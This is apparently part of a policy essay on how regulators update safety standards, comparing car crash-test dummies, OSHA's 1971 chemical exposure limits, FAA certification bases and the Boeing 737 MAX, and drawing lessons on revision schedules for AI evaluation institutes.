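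Mashaw and Harfst have argued since the 1980s that the courts changed how the car safety agency worked. The agency lost six of the ten cases about its rules decided between 1968 and 1978, including those on its two most ambitious standards, for passive restraints and antilock brakes. Judges wanted evidence that a device worked on real roads, which the agency could hardly supply for devices that manufacturers hadn't yet adopted.

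Judges were far more lenient about recalls. The agency could order one by showing that a safety-related part had failed in more than a trivial number of cars, without proving why it failed or that anyone had been hurt. Recalls rose from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–70 to more than 39 million in 1976–80. By 1978, lawyers and cost-benefit analysts had largely taken control of rule-writing from the engineers.

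If the agency did move from rules to recalls, safety probably suffered. A 2008 survey for Congress attributed only 2.4% of accidents to the condition of the vehicle. By the agency's own estimate, equipment associated with its standards saved 22,999 lives in 2002, and 97.5% of those lives were saved under Standard 208 and six other standards that dated from the early 1970s or before. However, these figures don't prove the value of forcing new technology, because within Standard 208 belts saved about six times as many people as airbags did. Belts had been a simple requirement since 1967, and they saved that many people only once state laws had persuaded people to wear them.

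Coglianese disputes that court decisions caused the change. If the 1972 losses had paralysed the agency, it should have issued fewer new rules soon afterwards, but it published an average of 56 final rule documents a year from 1973 to 1976, slightly more than in the four years before 1972. The average fell to 19 a year over the following decade. Proposals for new rules dropped sharply only after Congress banned the interlock in October 1974. The recall totals also include recalls that manufacturers began themselves, and the rate of defect recalls begun by the agency fell just after the 1972 losses.

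Coglianese suggests other causes. Once the agency had a standard for every main part of a car, it had fewer left to write. The public had become less enthusiastic, and the agency's budget for operations and research had been shrinking since 1972. Studies of the whole federal government don't find that lawsuits have halted rule-writing. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, for example, found that agencies facing many lawsuits issued rules somewhat faster than others. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that lawsuits cause paralysis, though it doesn't show that they speed up rules, since busy agencies may attract more lawsuits.

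In reply, Mashaw and Harfst argue that the number of rules hides a change in what they require. Later standards mostly required equipment that manufacturers were already installing, so the industry had little reason to sue. Of 18 life-saving technologies, 14 were already in at least half of new cars when the relevant standards took effect. But nine of those 14 belonged to the first set of standards, which Congress had wanted to reflect existing practice, so the figure is weaker evidence of a later change. The rule on rear-view cameras is a better example. When the agency adopted it in 2014, buyers could already get a camera on 85% of models.

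The two sides also disagree about costs. Coglianese points out that the average cost of safety standards rose from $268 per car in 1968–78 to $760 in 1991–2001, which doesn't suggest that the agency was pulling back. But airbags account for much of the increase, and by then Congress had ordered the agency to require them.

Coglianese is right that the courts didn't stop the agency from writing rules, and the timing suggests that the interlock did more damage than the court's decision on the dummy. But their effects are hard to separate, because the decision left the interlock as the only option. Mashaw and Harfst are more convincing about the agency's loss of ambition. Coglianese estimates that a rule has only about a 2% chance of ending in a court decision, but that average includes many minor amendments. Companies are more likely to sue over an expensive new requirement, and lawsuits of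 that kind would make officials cautious.

The agency has also issued voluntary guidelines on distracting screens in cars, which recommend that a driver be able to finish a task with glances of no more than two seconds each and 12 seconds in total. It chose guidelines partly because it could issue them faster and because it thought a "static rule" couldn't keep up with the technology. AI institutes make the same argument. But a manufacturer can ignore the guidelines, and a driver hurt as a result can't claim that the manufacturer broke a federal rule.

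### Keeping the target steady while the dummy changes

The regulations now keep the injury limits in Part 571 and the dummies in Part 572, so NHTSA can correct the test method without reopening the argument about how much injury is acceptable. Its *Anthropomorphic Test Dummy; Occupant Crash Protection* (1996) made small changes to a newer dummy's thighs and ankles, and the agency accepted that they might slightly affect the readings. Its *Anthropomorphic Test Devices, HIII 5th Percentile Female Test Dummy; Incorporation by Reference* (January 2025) revised the chest jacket of a dummy that represents a small woman, because the jackets in use no longer matched the specification and the agency wanted to limit the variation between manufacturers.

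For a bigger change, the agency let the old and new methods overlap. From 1986 manufacturers could test with either Hybrid II or its successor, Hybrid III, and the newer dummy did not become compulsory until September 1997. An AI test would need a much shorter overlap.

A new dummy can change how strict a standard is even if the number in the regulations stays the same. Suppose the new dummy's head accelerates 10% more than the old one's in the same crash. If the agency leaves the limit at 1,000, the standard becomes stricter, because a car would need to score below about 790 on the old dummy to pass. To require the same protection as before, the agency would have to raise the limit to about 1,270. An AI institute that increases its token budget has the same choice. It can adjust its threshold so that the same models pass, or leave it alone and admit that the standard has become stricter.

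A repeatable test can also miss a danger. For years the frontal crash test used only dummies of an average-sized man, and manufacturers designed airbags to protect a person of that size. Some of the airbags they sold in the 1990s inflated so forcefully that they killed more than 100 children. In 2000 the agency added tests with dummies of children and a small woman. In the Chrysler case, manufacturers had raised the danger to people sitting too close to an airbag, but the Sixth Circuit thought that continuing research was dealing with such problems. The judges rejected the dummy as unrepeatable, so they didn't decide whether it was a good guide to human injuries.

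## Workplace chemicals: limits adopted in 1971 and rarely changed

The car safety agency borrowed its first standards from industry practice and then amended them repeatedly. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, also began with borrowed standards but has managed to change very few of them. In 1971 it adopted legal limits for more than 400 chemicals in workplace air. Most are still in force, although OSHA considers many of them outdated and inadequate.

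### A two-year shortcut

For two years from April 1971, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 let the new agency adopt some existing standards without public comment or a hearing. These were federal standards that already applied to some employers and "national consensus standards", which private bodies write by agreement among the businesses and workers affected. The agency was supposed to adopt every such standard unless doing so wouldn't make workers safer.

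OSHA used the power after a month. On 29 May 1971 it issued a large set of standards, including the chemical limits, according to the law review article *The Wages Are Still Bitter*. It adopted more than 4,000 general industry standards in its first year, according to *Liberalism at Work*, a history of the agency.

About 400 of the chemical limits came from a 1968 list by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private association of specialists from government and universities. The Labor Department had already made that list binding on federal contractors, so it counted as an existing federal standard. OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014) adds that about 25 more limits came from the American Standards Association.

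ACGIH updates its list every year, but OSHA adopted a single edition. Some values in that edition were already decades old, as the industrial hygienist Dan Markiewicz points out in ISHN's *OSHA's exposure limits are dangerously out of date*. Most of the limits also dealt with a chemical's immediate effects and took little account of diseases that develop over years at lower concentrations.

### Toilet seats and hemlock ladders

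Many of the other standards had little to do with safety. One required toilets to have hinged seats, with open fronts if installed after a certain date. Another said that black streaks in western hemlock did not count as an irregularity in a wooden ladder. Time magazine cited both in 1978, when OSHA cancelled 928 of its roughly 10,000 regulations.

The ladder rule made some sense when it was advice to manufacturers choosing wood. Once it became law, it applied to employers, who mostly bought their ladders and couldn't check such details. According to the notice in the Federal Register (1978), OSHA most often withdrew general-industry rules because they were too detailed. It withdrew others because they protected property or the general public, which wasn't OSHA's job.

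OSHA proposed withdrawing about 700 general-industry provisions and withdrew 607 of them ten months later. It kept some after people objected, including a requirement for at least two exits from a building. In 1984 it removed another 153 provisions, most of which used "should" or similar words and so only gave advice (OSHA's *Revocation of Advisory and Repetitive Standards*, 1984). A legislature could create the same problem by making an AI institute's guidance binding without checking which parts are only suggestions.

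OSHA probably lost some political support because of the trivial rules. Between 1971 and 1976, members of Congress introduced an average of a hundred bills a year to restrict the agency, though employers had other reasons to oppose it. OSHA could have avoided much of the ridicule by adopting the chemical limits at once and using the remaining 23 months to sort through the other rules.

OSHA could withdraw these rules fairly easily because it only had to explain why workers didn't need them, but it had to prove much more to tighten a chemical limit.

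### 428 limits in one rule

After the two years ended, OSHA had to publish a proposal, take comments and hold a hearing if anyone asked for one. Courts require OSHA, like any agency, to give reasons for changing a policy, and they examine its evidence more closely than they do for most agencies.

In 1980 the Supreme Court made revision harder still. OSHA had cut the limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1 ppm, because it knew of no safe level. The Court rejected the new limit because OSHA hadn't first shown that workers faced a "significant risk" at 10 ppm. The Court gave a one-in-a-thousand chance of death as an example of a significant risk, and OSHA has since used that figure, measured over a 45-year working life, as a guide. OSHA didn't bring in a 1 ppm limit until 1987.

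By 1988, OSHA had issued only 24 standards for particular substances in 17 years. At that rate, setting standards for 428 substances would take about 300 years, so OSHA put them all into a single rule, which it proposed in June 1988 and finished the following January. The rule lowered 212 existing limits and added 164 new ones. Of the remaining 52, it left 51 unchanged and raised one, according to OSHA (1993). The agency estimated that the rule would prevent 683 deaths a year.

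To save time, OSHA considered only substances for which ACGIH recommended a new or stricter limit. About 90% of the final limits matched ACGIH's. OSHA also analyzed each substance more briefly than usual, arguing that courts had upheld its detailed work before, so it no longer needed to discuss every issue at such length.

Industry groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, sued. The industry groups complained that OSHA had regulated too many substances too quickly. The unions thought that several limits were too weak and that four years was too long to give employers to install ventilation and other controls. The challengers objected to only 23 of the 428 limits, but in July 1992 a federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, struck down all 428 in *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA*.

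The judges had no objection to a rule that covered many substances, or to using ACGIH's list to choose them. But they held that each limit "must be able to stand independently". For each substance, OSHA had to provide:

1. an estimate, or at least a reasoned explanation, of the risk at existing exposure levels;
2. reasons why the new limit would remove or substantially reduce that risk, as far as was feasible;
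3. evidence that each affected industry had, or could develop, the technology to meet the limit;
4. evidence that each industry could afford it.

OSHA's evidence was often weak. The agency cited no studies for its limit on fumes from welding aluminium. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent, it compared the cost to dry cleaners with the sales and profits of all personal services, including barbers and funeral homes. If dry cleaners earned a tenth of that sector's profits, a cost equal to 1% of the sector's profits would take 10% of theirs. OSHA also left out companies that remove grease from metal parts, the other main users of the solvent.

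Some limits were weak by OSHA's own standards. OSHA expected 40 extra deaths per 1,000 workers at its new limit for vinyl bromide, 40 times the level it normally treats as clearly significant. It had set the limit there because it lacked the time and staff for a closer analysis, but the court didn't accept that reason.

The court had good reasons to reject limits like these, but striking down the whole rule is harder to defend. American courts sometimes leave a faulty rule in force while the agency repairs it. The judges thought the method undermined every limit, so they also removed the 405 that nobody had specifically challenged. The unions had wanted stricter limits but were left with the old ones. The decision also penalised employers who had prepared early, since their competitors no longer had to install the same equipment.

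The judges accepted that a single rule might have been the only practical way to make such a large revision. But they said OSHA could use that approach only if Congress changed the law, which Congress hasn't done.

### n-Hexane at 500 parts per million

One of the substances was n-hexane, a solvent used in some glues and cleaning products. It can damage the nerves. In 1971, OSHA set a limit of 500 ppm, averaged over an eight-hour shift. The 1989 rule reduced the limit to 50 ppm, according to *n-Hexane* from NIOSH, the federal research institute for workplace health. NOAA's *Federal Occupation Safety and Health Standards* states that OSHA returned to the older limits on 22 March 1993, after the court's decision.

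The legal limit is still 500 ppm, while both NIOSH and ACGIH recommend 50 ppm, according to OSHA's *Hexane (n-Hexane)*. Suppose a worker spends six hours gluing shoes in air that contains 400 ppm and two hours packing them where the level is 40 ppm. The average is

(6 × 400 + 2 × 40) / 8 = 310 ppm.

The employer is within the federal limit, but the worker is breathing more than six times the recommended level.

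OSHA adopted the 500 ppm limit in 1971 without having to estimate its health benefits or show that industries could meet it. To restore the 1989 limit of 50 ppm, it would have to estimate how much nerve damage occurs at current exposures and how much of it the lower limit would prevent. It would also have to work out, for shoe factories and every other industry that uses the solvent, what equipment they need to reach 50 ppm and whether they can afford it.

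Many workers have better protection than the federal limits provide. California enforces its own limits, and Oregon's workplace agency has reviewed the old limit for manganese (Oregon OSHA (2021)). Many large companies use stricter limits of their own. OSHA publishes other bodies' recommendations alongside its legal limits and encourages employers to consider them. But a small company may look up only the legal limit and assume its workers are safe.

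### How rarely and slowly the limits change

Since 1970, OSHA has used its full procedure to set new limits for 16 substances, by its own count. It has also issued rules without numerical limits for 13 substances that cause cancer. About 95% of the current limits date from 1971, according to ISHN's *OSHA chemical exposure standards dangerously out of date*.

*Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, examined 58 major workplace standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. OSHA took an average of seven years and nine months to issue each one, with a range from 15 months to 19 years. Health standards averaged six years and four months. The fastest was the 1989 chemical rule, which is no longer in force.

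OSHA takes about 50% longer to issue a standard than the Environmental Protection Agency and at least twice as long as the Transportation Department, according to The Washington Times (2012), so general federal procedure can't fully explain the delay. The experts and officials GAO interviewed blamed strict court review, changing priorities and the growing number of required analyses. To study feasibility, for example, OSHA staff usually have to visit workplaces, which they can do only with the employer's permission.

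Deadlines seem to speed up standard-setting. Congress or a court had set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards, and these took about half as long as the others. But Congress also excused at least three of the nine from certain procedures, which may explain some of the difference.

OSHA made a smaller attempt in 1995. It identified 60 priority substances, cut the list to 20 and then chose seven for detailed study. After several years, it had changed none of the limits. For some of the seven, exposure had already fallen or companies had introduced controls voluntarily. For others, the remaining analysis would have taken too many staff. Almost everyone OSHA consulted agreed that the limits needed updating, but no group fully supported its plan.

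The unions also disliked the usual method, which an AFL-CIO official described to the Senate in 1991 as "frustrating and painfully slow" (Multinational Monitor, 1992). Yet the AFL-CIO was then in court against the one rule that had been made faster, because it considered the limits too weak.

### The missing way to update

Adopting the chemical limits in 1971 was still a good decision. Workers got more than 400 legal limits almost at once, whereas OSHA's normal procedure produced only 24 standards in the next 17 years. The 500 ppm limit for n-hexane is too high, but it does rule out even higher exposures, such as 2,000 ppm. Government contractors already had to follow most of the limits, so many employers knew them.

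The protection was weaker in practice because OSHA had few inspectors and imposed small fines. In 1980 it inspected workplaces employing only about 5% of the workers it covered. But stricter limits wouldn't have solved that problem, and without any limits the inspectors would have had much less to enforce.

The real fault was that Congress created an easy way to adopt standards and no equally easy way to update them.

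| | Adopting a limit in 1971 | Changing it later |
|---|---|---|
| Public comment | Not required | Required |
| Hearing | Not required | Required if anyone asks |
| Proof of significant risk | Not required | Required for each substance |
| Proof of feasibility | Not required | Required for each industry |
| Deadline | Two years | Usually none |

A senator or company could defend each requirement in the right-hand column. But together they keep an old limit in place that never had to meet them, even when the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for its replacement. Congress had expected OSHA to keep improving the first standards, and a Senate committee called it essential that they be "constantly improved and replaced as new knowledge and techniques are developed". But the Act didn't require regular reviews, whereas the Clean Air Act requires them for certain air pollutants.

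The Act contains another fast procedure, for emergencies. OSHA can issue a temporary standard if workers face "grave danger", but it must then begin the normal procedure for a permanent one. As of 2012, it hadn't used this power since 1983 because the necessary evidence was hard to assemble. An emergency power is also poorly suited to replacing hundreds of limits that have gradually gone out of date.

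Some of the experts GAO interviewed suggested that Congress let OSHA revise a group of old health standards together, relying on newer industry consensus standards. ISHN's *Updating the PELs take two* proposed that an advisory committee review each substance every three to five years. The AI control standards due in January 2027 could also come with a review schedule.

A shortcut for updating limits would also have risks. ACGIH considers only health when it sets its limits, not cost or whether employers have the technology to meet them, and it opposes turning them into law without further analysis. The perchloroethylene case shows how a quick revision can overlook the industry that has to pay for it. OSHA could reduce that risk by adopting undisputed limits quickly and saving the full analysis for those that an industry or union challenges with evidence. With that approach, OSHA would have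 needed 23 detailed studies in 1989 instead of 428.

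## Aircraft: fixing the rules on the day of application

American aviation officials amend their safety rules far more often than OSHA has changed its chemical limits. They avoid much of the disruption by holding each new aircraft design to the rules in force on the day its manufacturer applied for approval. Engineers can then work to fixed rules for several years while officials keep improving the rules for later designs. But a successful design can last for half a century, and its newest versions may still follow some of the old rules.

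### A rulebook in a loose-leaf binder

The *Air Commerce Act* (1926) made the U.S. Department of Commerce responsible for certifying aircraft and fostering air commerce, so the same officials had to both promote and regulate the industry. The first regulations from the department's new Aeronautics Branch, a distant predecessor of today's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), took effect on 31 December 1926. According to the FAA's *William P MacCracken Jr*, a profile of the branch's first chief, the regulations followed many conferences with manufacturers, pilots, operators, the armed forces and the Post Office.

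Manufacturers also helped apply the rules. The Act let the Secretary of Commerce demand full details of a design, including the calculations behind it, but he could accept reports from "properly qualified persons" on the manufacturer's own staff. The FAA still delegates much of its checking in this way, and this delegation became a central issue in the Boeing 737 MAX case.

The first edition, the Aeronautics Branch's *Air commerce regulations, effective Dec. 31, 1926* (1926), had 45 loose-leaf pages, so officials could replace one page without reprinting the rest. The Aeronautics Branch (1929) reissued the regulations with amendments less than three years later. By January 1936 they had grown into several bulletins, including one on repairs, the Bureau of Air Commerce's *Alteration and Repair of Aircraft* (1936). The Civil Air Regulations began to replace the bulletins in late 1937. A manufacturer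 in business throughout this period therefore worked under at least three versions of the rules in a dozen years.

If the first case was typical, approval was probably too quick for these revisions to affect many designs partway through. According to *First Type Certificate*, the Buhl company applied on 31 January 1927 for the first type certificate, which approves a design rather than a single aircraft. It received the certificate 57 days later for the Airster, a three-seat open biplane. Approving a large airliner now takes about five years, long enough for officials to change the rules several times.

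### How the freeze works

An aircraft design's certification basis is the set of rules it has to meet. Under *§ 21.17 Designation of applicable regulations* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, this consists mainly of the requirements in effect on the date of application. Applying takes little more than a form, a drawing of the aircraft from three sides and whatever preliminary data the company has, so a manufacturer can fix the rules long before finishing the design.

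An expiry date stops companies from holding on to old rules this way. An application lasts five years for a large transport aircraft and three for most other types, unless the FAA agrees at the start to a longer period. A company that runs out of time can apply again under the current rules, or extend the old application by choosing a new date no more than five years before the FAA issues the certificate.

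The freeze has exceptions. If a company chooses to follow a later rule, it must also follow any others the FAA considers directly related, so it can't adopt only the parts of a revision that suit it. Some safety improvements apply even to designs the FAA has already approved, much like a backfit at a nuclear plant. The FAA can also order airlines to correct an unsafe condition in aircraft already flying.

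When an aircraft design includes new technology that the existing rules don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions, which apply only to that design and must make it as safe as the general rules would. For example, when Cranfield Aerospace wanted to fit a Cessna 525 with winglets and an automatic system that reduces the load on the wings, the agency proposed conditions for how the system and the structure would work together (the FAA's *Special Conditions*).

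Special conditions let officials deal with an invention without first rewriting the rules for everyone. But if they keep writing similar conditions, manufacturers have to learn the real requirements from many individual cases. In June 2026 the FAA proposed revising the general rules so that fewer special conditions and exemptions would be needed. NATA's *FAA Proposes Updates to Transport Airplane Certification Standards* (2026) reports that the changes cover cabin layout and evacuation, among other things.

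Later versions of an approved design come under the changed-product rule. Until 2000 a manufacturer could usually keep the original rules for them. The FAA then changed the default because, as the U.S. Department of Transportation explained, companies were producing fewer completely new designs and more repeated changes to old ones. The eCFR's *§ 21.101 Designation of applicable regulations* now requires the changed parts, and any areas the change affects, to meet the newest rules. A company can use older ones in three situations:

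- The FAA finds that the change isn't significant.
- The change doesn't affect the part in question.
- Meeting the newest rule would add little to safety or would be impractical.

A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the aircraft's approval no longer hold. If the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to re-examine almost the whole design, the company needs a new type certificate.

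### An imaginary airliner

Suppose a company develops a 150-seat airliner that uses a new kind of battery.

| Date | Event | Effect on the airliner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2010 | The company applies for a type certificate | It must meet the rules in force that day |
| June 2011 | The FAA adopts a stricter rule on seats | None yet |
| October 2012 | The FAA writes special conditions for the battery | They apply to this design only |
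| May 2013 | The FAA adopts a new rule on cockpit warnings | None |
| 1 March 2015 | The application expires, and the company extends it | It will need a later date for its rules |
| 1 September 2016 | The FAA approves the design | The company chooses 1 September 2011, so the seat rule now applies |
| 1 April 2024 | The company applies to add a longer version with new engines | The rules of April 2024 apply by default |

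The 18-month delay costs the company a new set of seats, but it still escapes the 2013 rule on warnings.

If the FAA finds the 2024 change significant, the new engines and longer body must meet the 2024 rules. The doors are unchanged and unaffected by the change, so they keep the 2011 rules. The cockpit is harder to classify. The new engines need new warnings, so the change affects the warning system, which should now meet the 2013 rule. But the company could argue that replacing the system, and retraining thousands of pilots to use it, would cost too much for a small gain in safety. If the FAA agreed, an aircraft built in 2045 could have a warning system that met only the 2011 rules.

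### What the 737 MAX kept from earlier rules

The FAA approved the first Boeing 737 in December 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth derivative. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a study by NASA and aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions, dates Boeing's application to 30 June 2012 and the FAA's approval to 8 March 2017, less than four months before the five-year limit. A timeline by the Department of Transportation's inspector general puts the initial application in January 2012, which would place the approval just outside the limit.

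Boeing listed 201 significant changes between the 737 MAX and the previous model, and in July 2012 the FAA classified the whole package as significant, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Boeing 737 MAX Report*. The newest rules therefore applied by default. But about 40 regulations had exceptions of some kind, so the certification basis was a mixture of rules from 1967, 2012 and the years between.

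The exception that attracted the most attention concerned cockpit warnings. The newer rule required alerts to reach pilots through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing, and required designers to prevent unnecessary alerts. Boeing's other current airliners had a central system to display faults and help pilots decide which to deal with first, but the MAX mostly kept the previous model's warnings. In a June 2012 presentation, Boeing staff planned to argue that the "cost of complying" was "not commensurate with degree of safety improvement", and wanted the finance department's help on "how to structure our cost story". The FAA accepted the argument.

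Boeing also wanted to keep the cockpit the same so that pilots of the previous model wouldn't need simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines, which had 200 firm orders, a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Airlines had invested in pilots who knew the old cockpit, which gave Boeing a strong commercial reason to seek exceptions from newer rules.

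### What the investigators blamed

The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward and higher on the wings, which made its nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions. Boeing countered this with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. False readings from a sensor that measures the wing's angle to the oncoming air repeatedly set off MCAS on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

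The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed-product rule, which worked for separate changes but was inadequate for judging how many changes add up, how systems interact and how pilots cope with the result. The clearest example is the sensor, which was the same as on the previous model and wasn't affected by MCAS, so the rule gave no reason to re-examine it. But the sensor did affect MCAS, and the review recommended that the FAA also look at areas "affecting a change".

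The Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* similarly found that officials had followed the process, but that their guidance didn't deal properly with new technology in old aircraft models.

Investigators disagreed about whether a new type certificate would have prevented the crashes. Nobody built that version of the aircraft, so all the views on this are opinion. The Transportation Secretary's special committee asked a range of experts, and each said a new certificate wouldn't have made the MAX safer. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the aircraft called this conclusion "utterly incorrect". The House committee's majority staff thought it reasonable to believe that a new certificate might have helped, because engineers would have had to assess all the systems together. Some experts also thought that a modern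 warning system might have reduced the pilots' confusion.

Still, a new application would not have prevented some of the worst errors, because the FAA hadn't kept its own guidance and rules current. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a fault within four seconds, in which time MCAS would move the stabiliser only about 1 degree. This followed FAA guidance that used a three-second reaction time dating back to at least 1968, and the reviewers found no studies to support it. The MAX did have to meet the latest rule on assessing system failures, but the FAA had received recommendations in 2001 for updating that rule and didn't update it in line with them until 2024.

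Boeing and the FAA also failed to apply an available newer rule, which requires a manufacturer to show that trained pilots can safely use each piece of cockpit equipment, alone and in combination with the rest. Boeing didn't identify MCAS as covered by the rule, so nobody assessed MCAS against it.

The House committee mostly blamed the conduct of Boeing and the FAA. Its *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) names Boeing's faulty technical assumptions, its managers' lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA. Boeing later made MCAS much more powerful without updating all the safety documents, and MCAS was removed from the draft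 pilots' manual during certification. The FAA had delegated most of the approvals to Boeing staff, some of whom reported undue pressure, and its own engineers never had a complete picture of the software.

So the old rules seem to have been a contributing cause at most. There is stronger evidence against the way the changed-product rule divides an aircraft into affected and unaffected parts than against the age of any particular requirement.

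### What Congress changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, the act requires major changes to how the FAA certifies transport aircraft. For example, manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the agency, and the FAA has more control over the company employees who act on its behalf.

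The Act also removed the discretion that had let Boeing keep its old warnings. From 27 December 2022, the FAA could not certify a transport aircraft without a modern crew-alerting system. Two versions of Boeing's MAX, the 737-7 and 737-10, were still awaiting approval at the deadline. Two days later Congress exempted applications made before 27 December 2020, with conditions. PolicyRisk's *§44744 Flight Crew Alerting* explains that new MAX aircraft must have certain safety improvements starting one year after the 737-10 receives its certificate. Airlines have three years from the date of that certificate to modify the MAX aircraft they already fly, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 49, §44744*. The improvements, which Boeing must pay for, include a better way of measuring the wing's angle to the air and a means of silencing false alarms.

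This is a sensible form of grandfathering. Pilots keep a familiar cockpit, but the exemption requires specific repairs to every aircraft by a deadline.

Changing the changed-product rule itself has taken longer. The 2020 Act led to an international working group in 2021 and an FAA advisory committee in 2024. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (July 2026) recommends clearer definitions of "impractical" and "affected area", a repeated search for everything a change affects, and public comment on exceptions that companies seek on the grounds that compliance is impractical. It also recommends that the FAA ignore later amendments to the rules when deciding whether a change is significant. That would make decisions more predictable, but the FAA would lose a reason to look harder at a design held to rules that are far out of date. In August 2026 the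 three exceptions were still in force.

### Why AI models would strain the system

AI models don't have type certificates, so any lesson for them is an inference. Keeping a test protocol fixed for five years would plainly be too long. In February 2026, the British institute estimated that the time horizon on cyber tasks was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 7,000-fold in five years, but only by a little more than half in three months. An institute could therefore probably promise a developer the same protocol for about three months, provided the promise lapsed if the developer delayed the release.

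The day the developer hands over a finished version for testing would be a safer starting date than the day training begins. A protocol fixed when training began could be out of date before the model existed.

Special conditions would be harder to copy, because an engineer can point to a new battery on a drawing, but people may discover a model's new ability only when they test for it, perhaps after release. Even with aircraft, the FAA overlooked the importance of MCAS, which Boeing had briefly mentioned in a 2012 document. An AI institute would need to be able to add tests after seeing what a model can do, so a developer could never know the full list in advance.

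The idea of an unaffected part fits AI worst of all. Extra training in one skill can change a model's behaviour in others. The British institute has seen a later version of the same model complete an attack that the earlier one couldn't. Better tools or a larger token budget can also make an unchanged model more capable. As with the sensor and MCAS, the danger may come from connecting something old to something new. Retesting the whole system would usually be safer than arguing about which parts a change affects.

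Retrofitting should be easier for AI models than for aircraft, however. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every customer in a day, whereas airlines get three years to modify their 737s. That leaves less reason to let an old version stay in use for long, except when people have downloaded the model and the developer can't recall it.

AI institutes could adopt the written certification basis with few changes. For each evaluation, they could publish the model version tested, the date and version of the protocol, the token budget and tools, and any tests they skipped. They would also have to state accurately which tests they ran only in part. The MAX's official data sheet implied that the rule on cockpit equipment covered the whole aircraft, when Boeing had applied it to only part.

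## Ways of changing a standard, compared

A dated record of which rules applied, like the one the FAA keeps for each aircraft design, makes rule changes easier to manage. It doesn't determine how often the rules should change or who should pay for the changes. The AI institutes and the older agencies have handled those questions very differently.

| Case | Held fixed | Could change | Who paid for changes | Older approvals | What went wrong |
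|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British cyber tests | Token budget on easier tasks | Tasks, ranges, budget on harder tasks | Mostly the institute | None to protect | The fixed budget understated newer models |
| American AI guidance | Nothing, since the advice is in draft | The whole text | Readers who used a draft | None to protect | Drafts went out of date unfinished |
| International nuclear inspections | The version each country accepted | The text offered for later agreements | Countries that accepted wider inspection | Continued under the old version | Gaps lasted for decades |
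| EU AI Act | General duties | Technical standards and starting dates | Companies that had prepared early | Systems on sale exempt until their design changes significantly | Standards came late |
| American nuclear plants | Little before the backfit rules of the 1980s | Requirements, even during construction | Utilities and their customers | Open to new requirements | Builders had to redo finished work |
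| Car safety | Injury limits | Dummies and starting dates | Manufacturers | New rules covered new cars | Passive restraints came 14 years late |
| Workplace chemicals | Limits from 1971 | Very little in practice | Employers, when a limit did change | No approvals, one limit for everyone | Most limits are over 50 years old |
| Aircraft | Rules on the date of application | Rules for later designs | Makers of new designs | Kept, with exceptions | Old rules survived in new versions |

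Several of these failures came from choosing the wrong part of a standard to hold constant or to change. The British institute kept its token budget constant when it needed to grow with the models. Nuclear regulators changed the requirements for pipes and cables that workers had already installed.

The expense of changing a standard is also easier to see than the harm from leaving it alone. A utility that has to rebuild part of a plant knows what it spent and can sue or lobby, while a worker who breathes too much n-hexane may never connect the resulting nerve damage with an exposure limit from 1971. Agencies therefore hear more about revisions that cost too much than about revisions they never made.

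### How long to wait between revisions

A simple model shows how the two costs trade off. It is only an illustration, and all the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose each revision costs C, including the institute's own work and whatever other people spend on adjusting. A new standard starts fully up to date. After that, the yearly cost of its being out of date grows at a steady rate s, as more dangerous models pass a test that has become too easy. If the institute revises every T years, that yearly cost climbs from zero to sT and averages sT/2. Revisions cost C/T a year, so

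average yearly cost = C/T + sT/2

The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, which happens at

T = √(2C/s)

With C = 12 and s = 6, in millions of pounds, the best interval is two years and the average cost is £12 million a year. If the technology speeds up and s quadruples to 24, the best interval only halves, to one year, because more frequent revisions also cost money. The average cost rises to £24 million a year, compared with £30 million for an institute that kept its two-year cycle.

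In this model, an interval twice or half as long as the best one always costs 25% more than the minimum, so an institute doesn't need to know C and s precisely. But an interval ten times too long costs about five times the minimum, and OSHA's chemical limits would be in that range if five years were the right interval for them.

Tasks, methods and legal duties probably differ widely in C and s. Tasks are the easiest to replace. A new legal duty may require a vote in parliament, new contracts and new staff, but it goes out of date slowly.

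| Part | C (£ million) | s (£ million a year, each year) | Best interval | Average yearly cost (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | 3 | 24 | 6 months | 12 |
| Test methods | 12 | 24 | 1 year | 24 |
| Legal duties | 75 | 6 | 5 years | 30 |

The three cost £66 million a year when revised separately. If they were all in one document that officials had to revise as a whole, C would be 90 and s would be 54. The best interval would be about 22 months, and the average cost would rise to £99 million a year. Officials would change the duties nearly three times too often and the tasks nearly four times too rarely. This assumes that the costs can be added together, but it gives a good reason to keep test questions out of legislation.

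The model leaves out gaming. Developers get better at passing a test the longer it stays the same, so each extra month of delay probably does more harm than the last. A known revision date also gives developers a reason to release an AI model just before the harder test takes effect.

Progress doesn't come at a steady rate either. Two AI systems solved the British institute's hardest cyber range the first time it was used, and no revision schedule would have helped. The model also treats every revision as equally harmful, but companies may stop preparing for requirements they expect to change again, so the tenth revision in three years could do more harm than the first.

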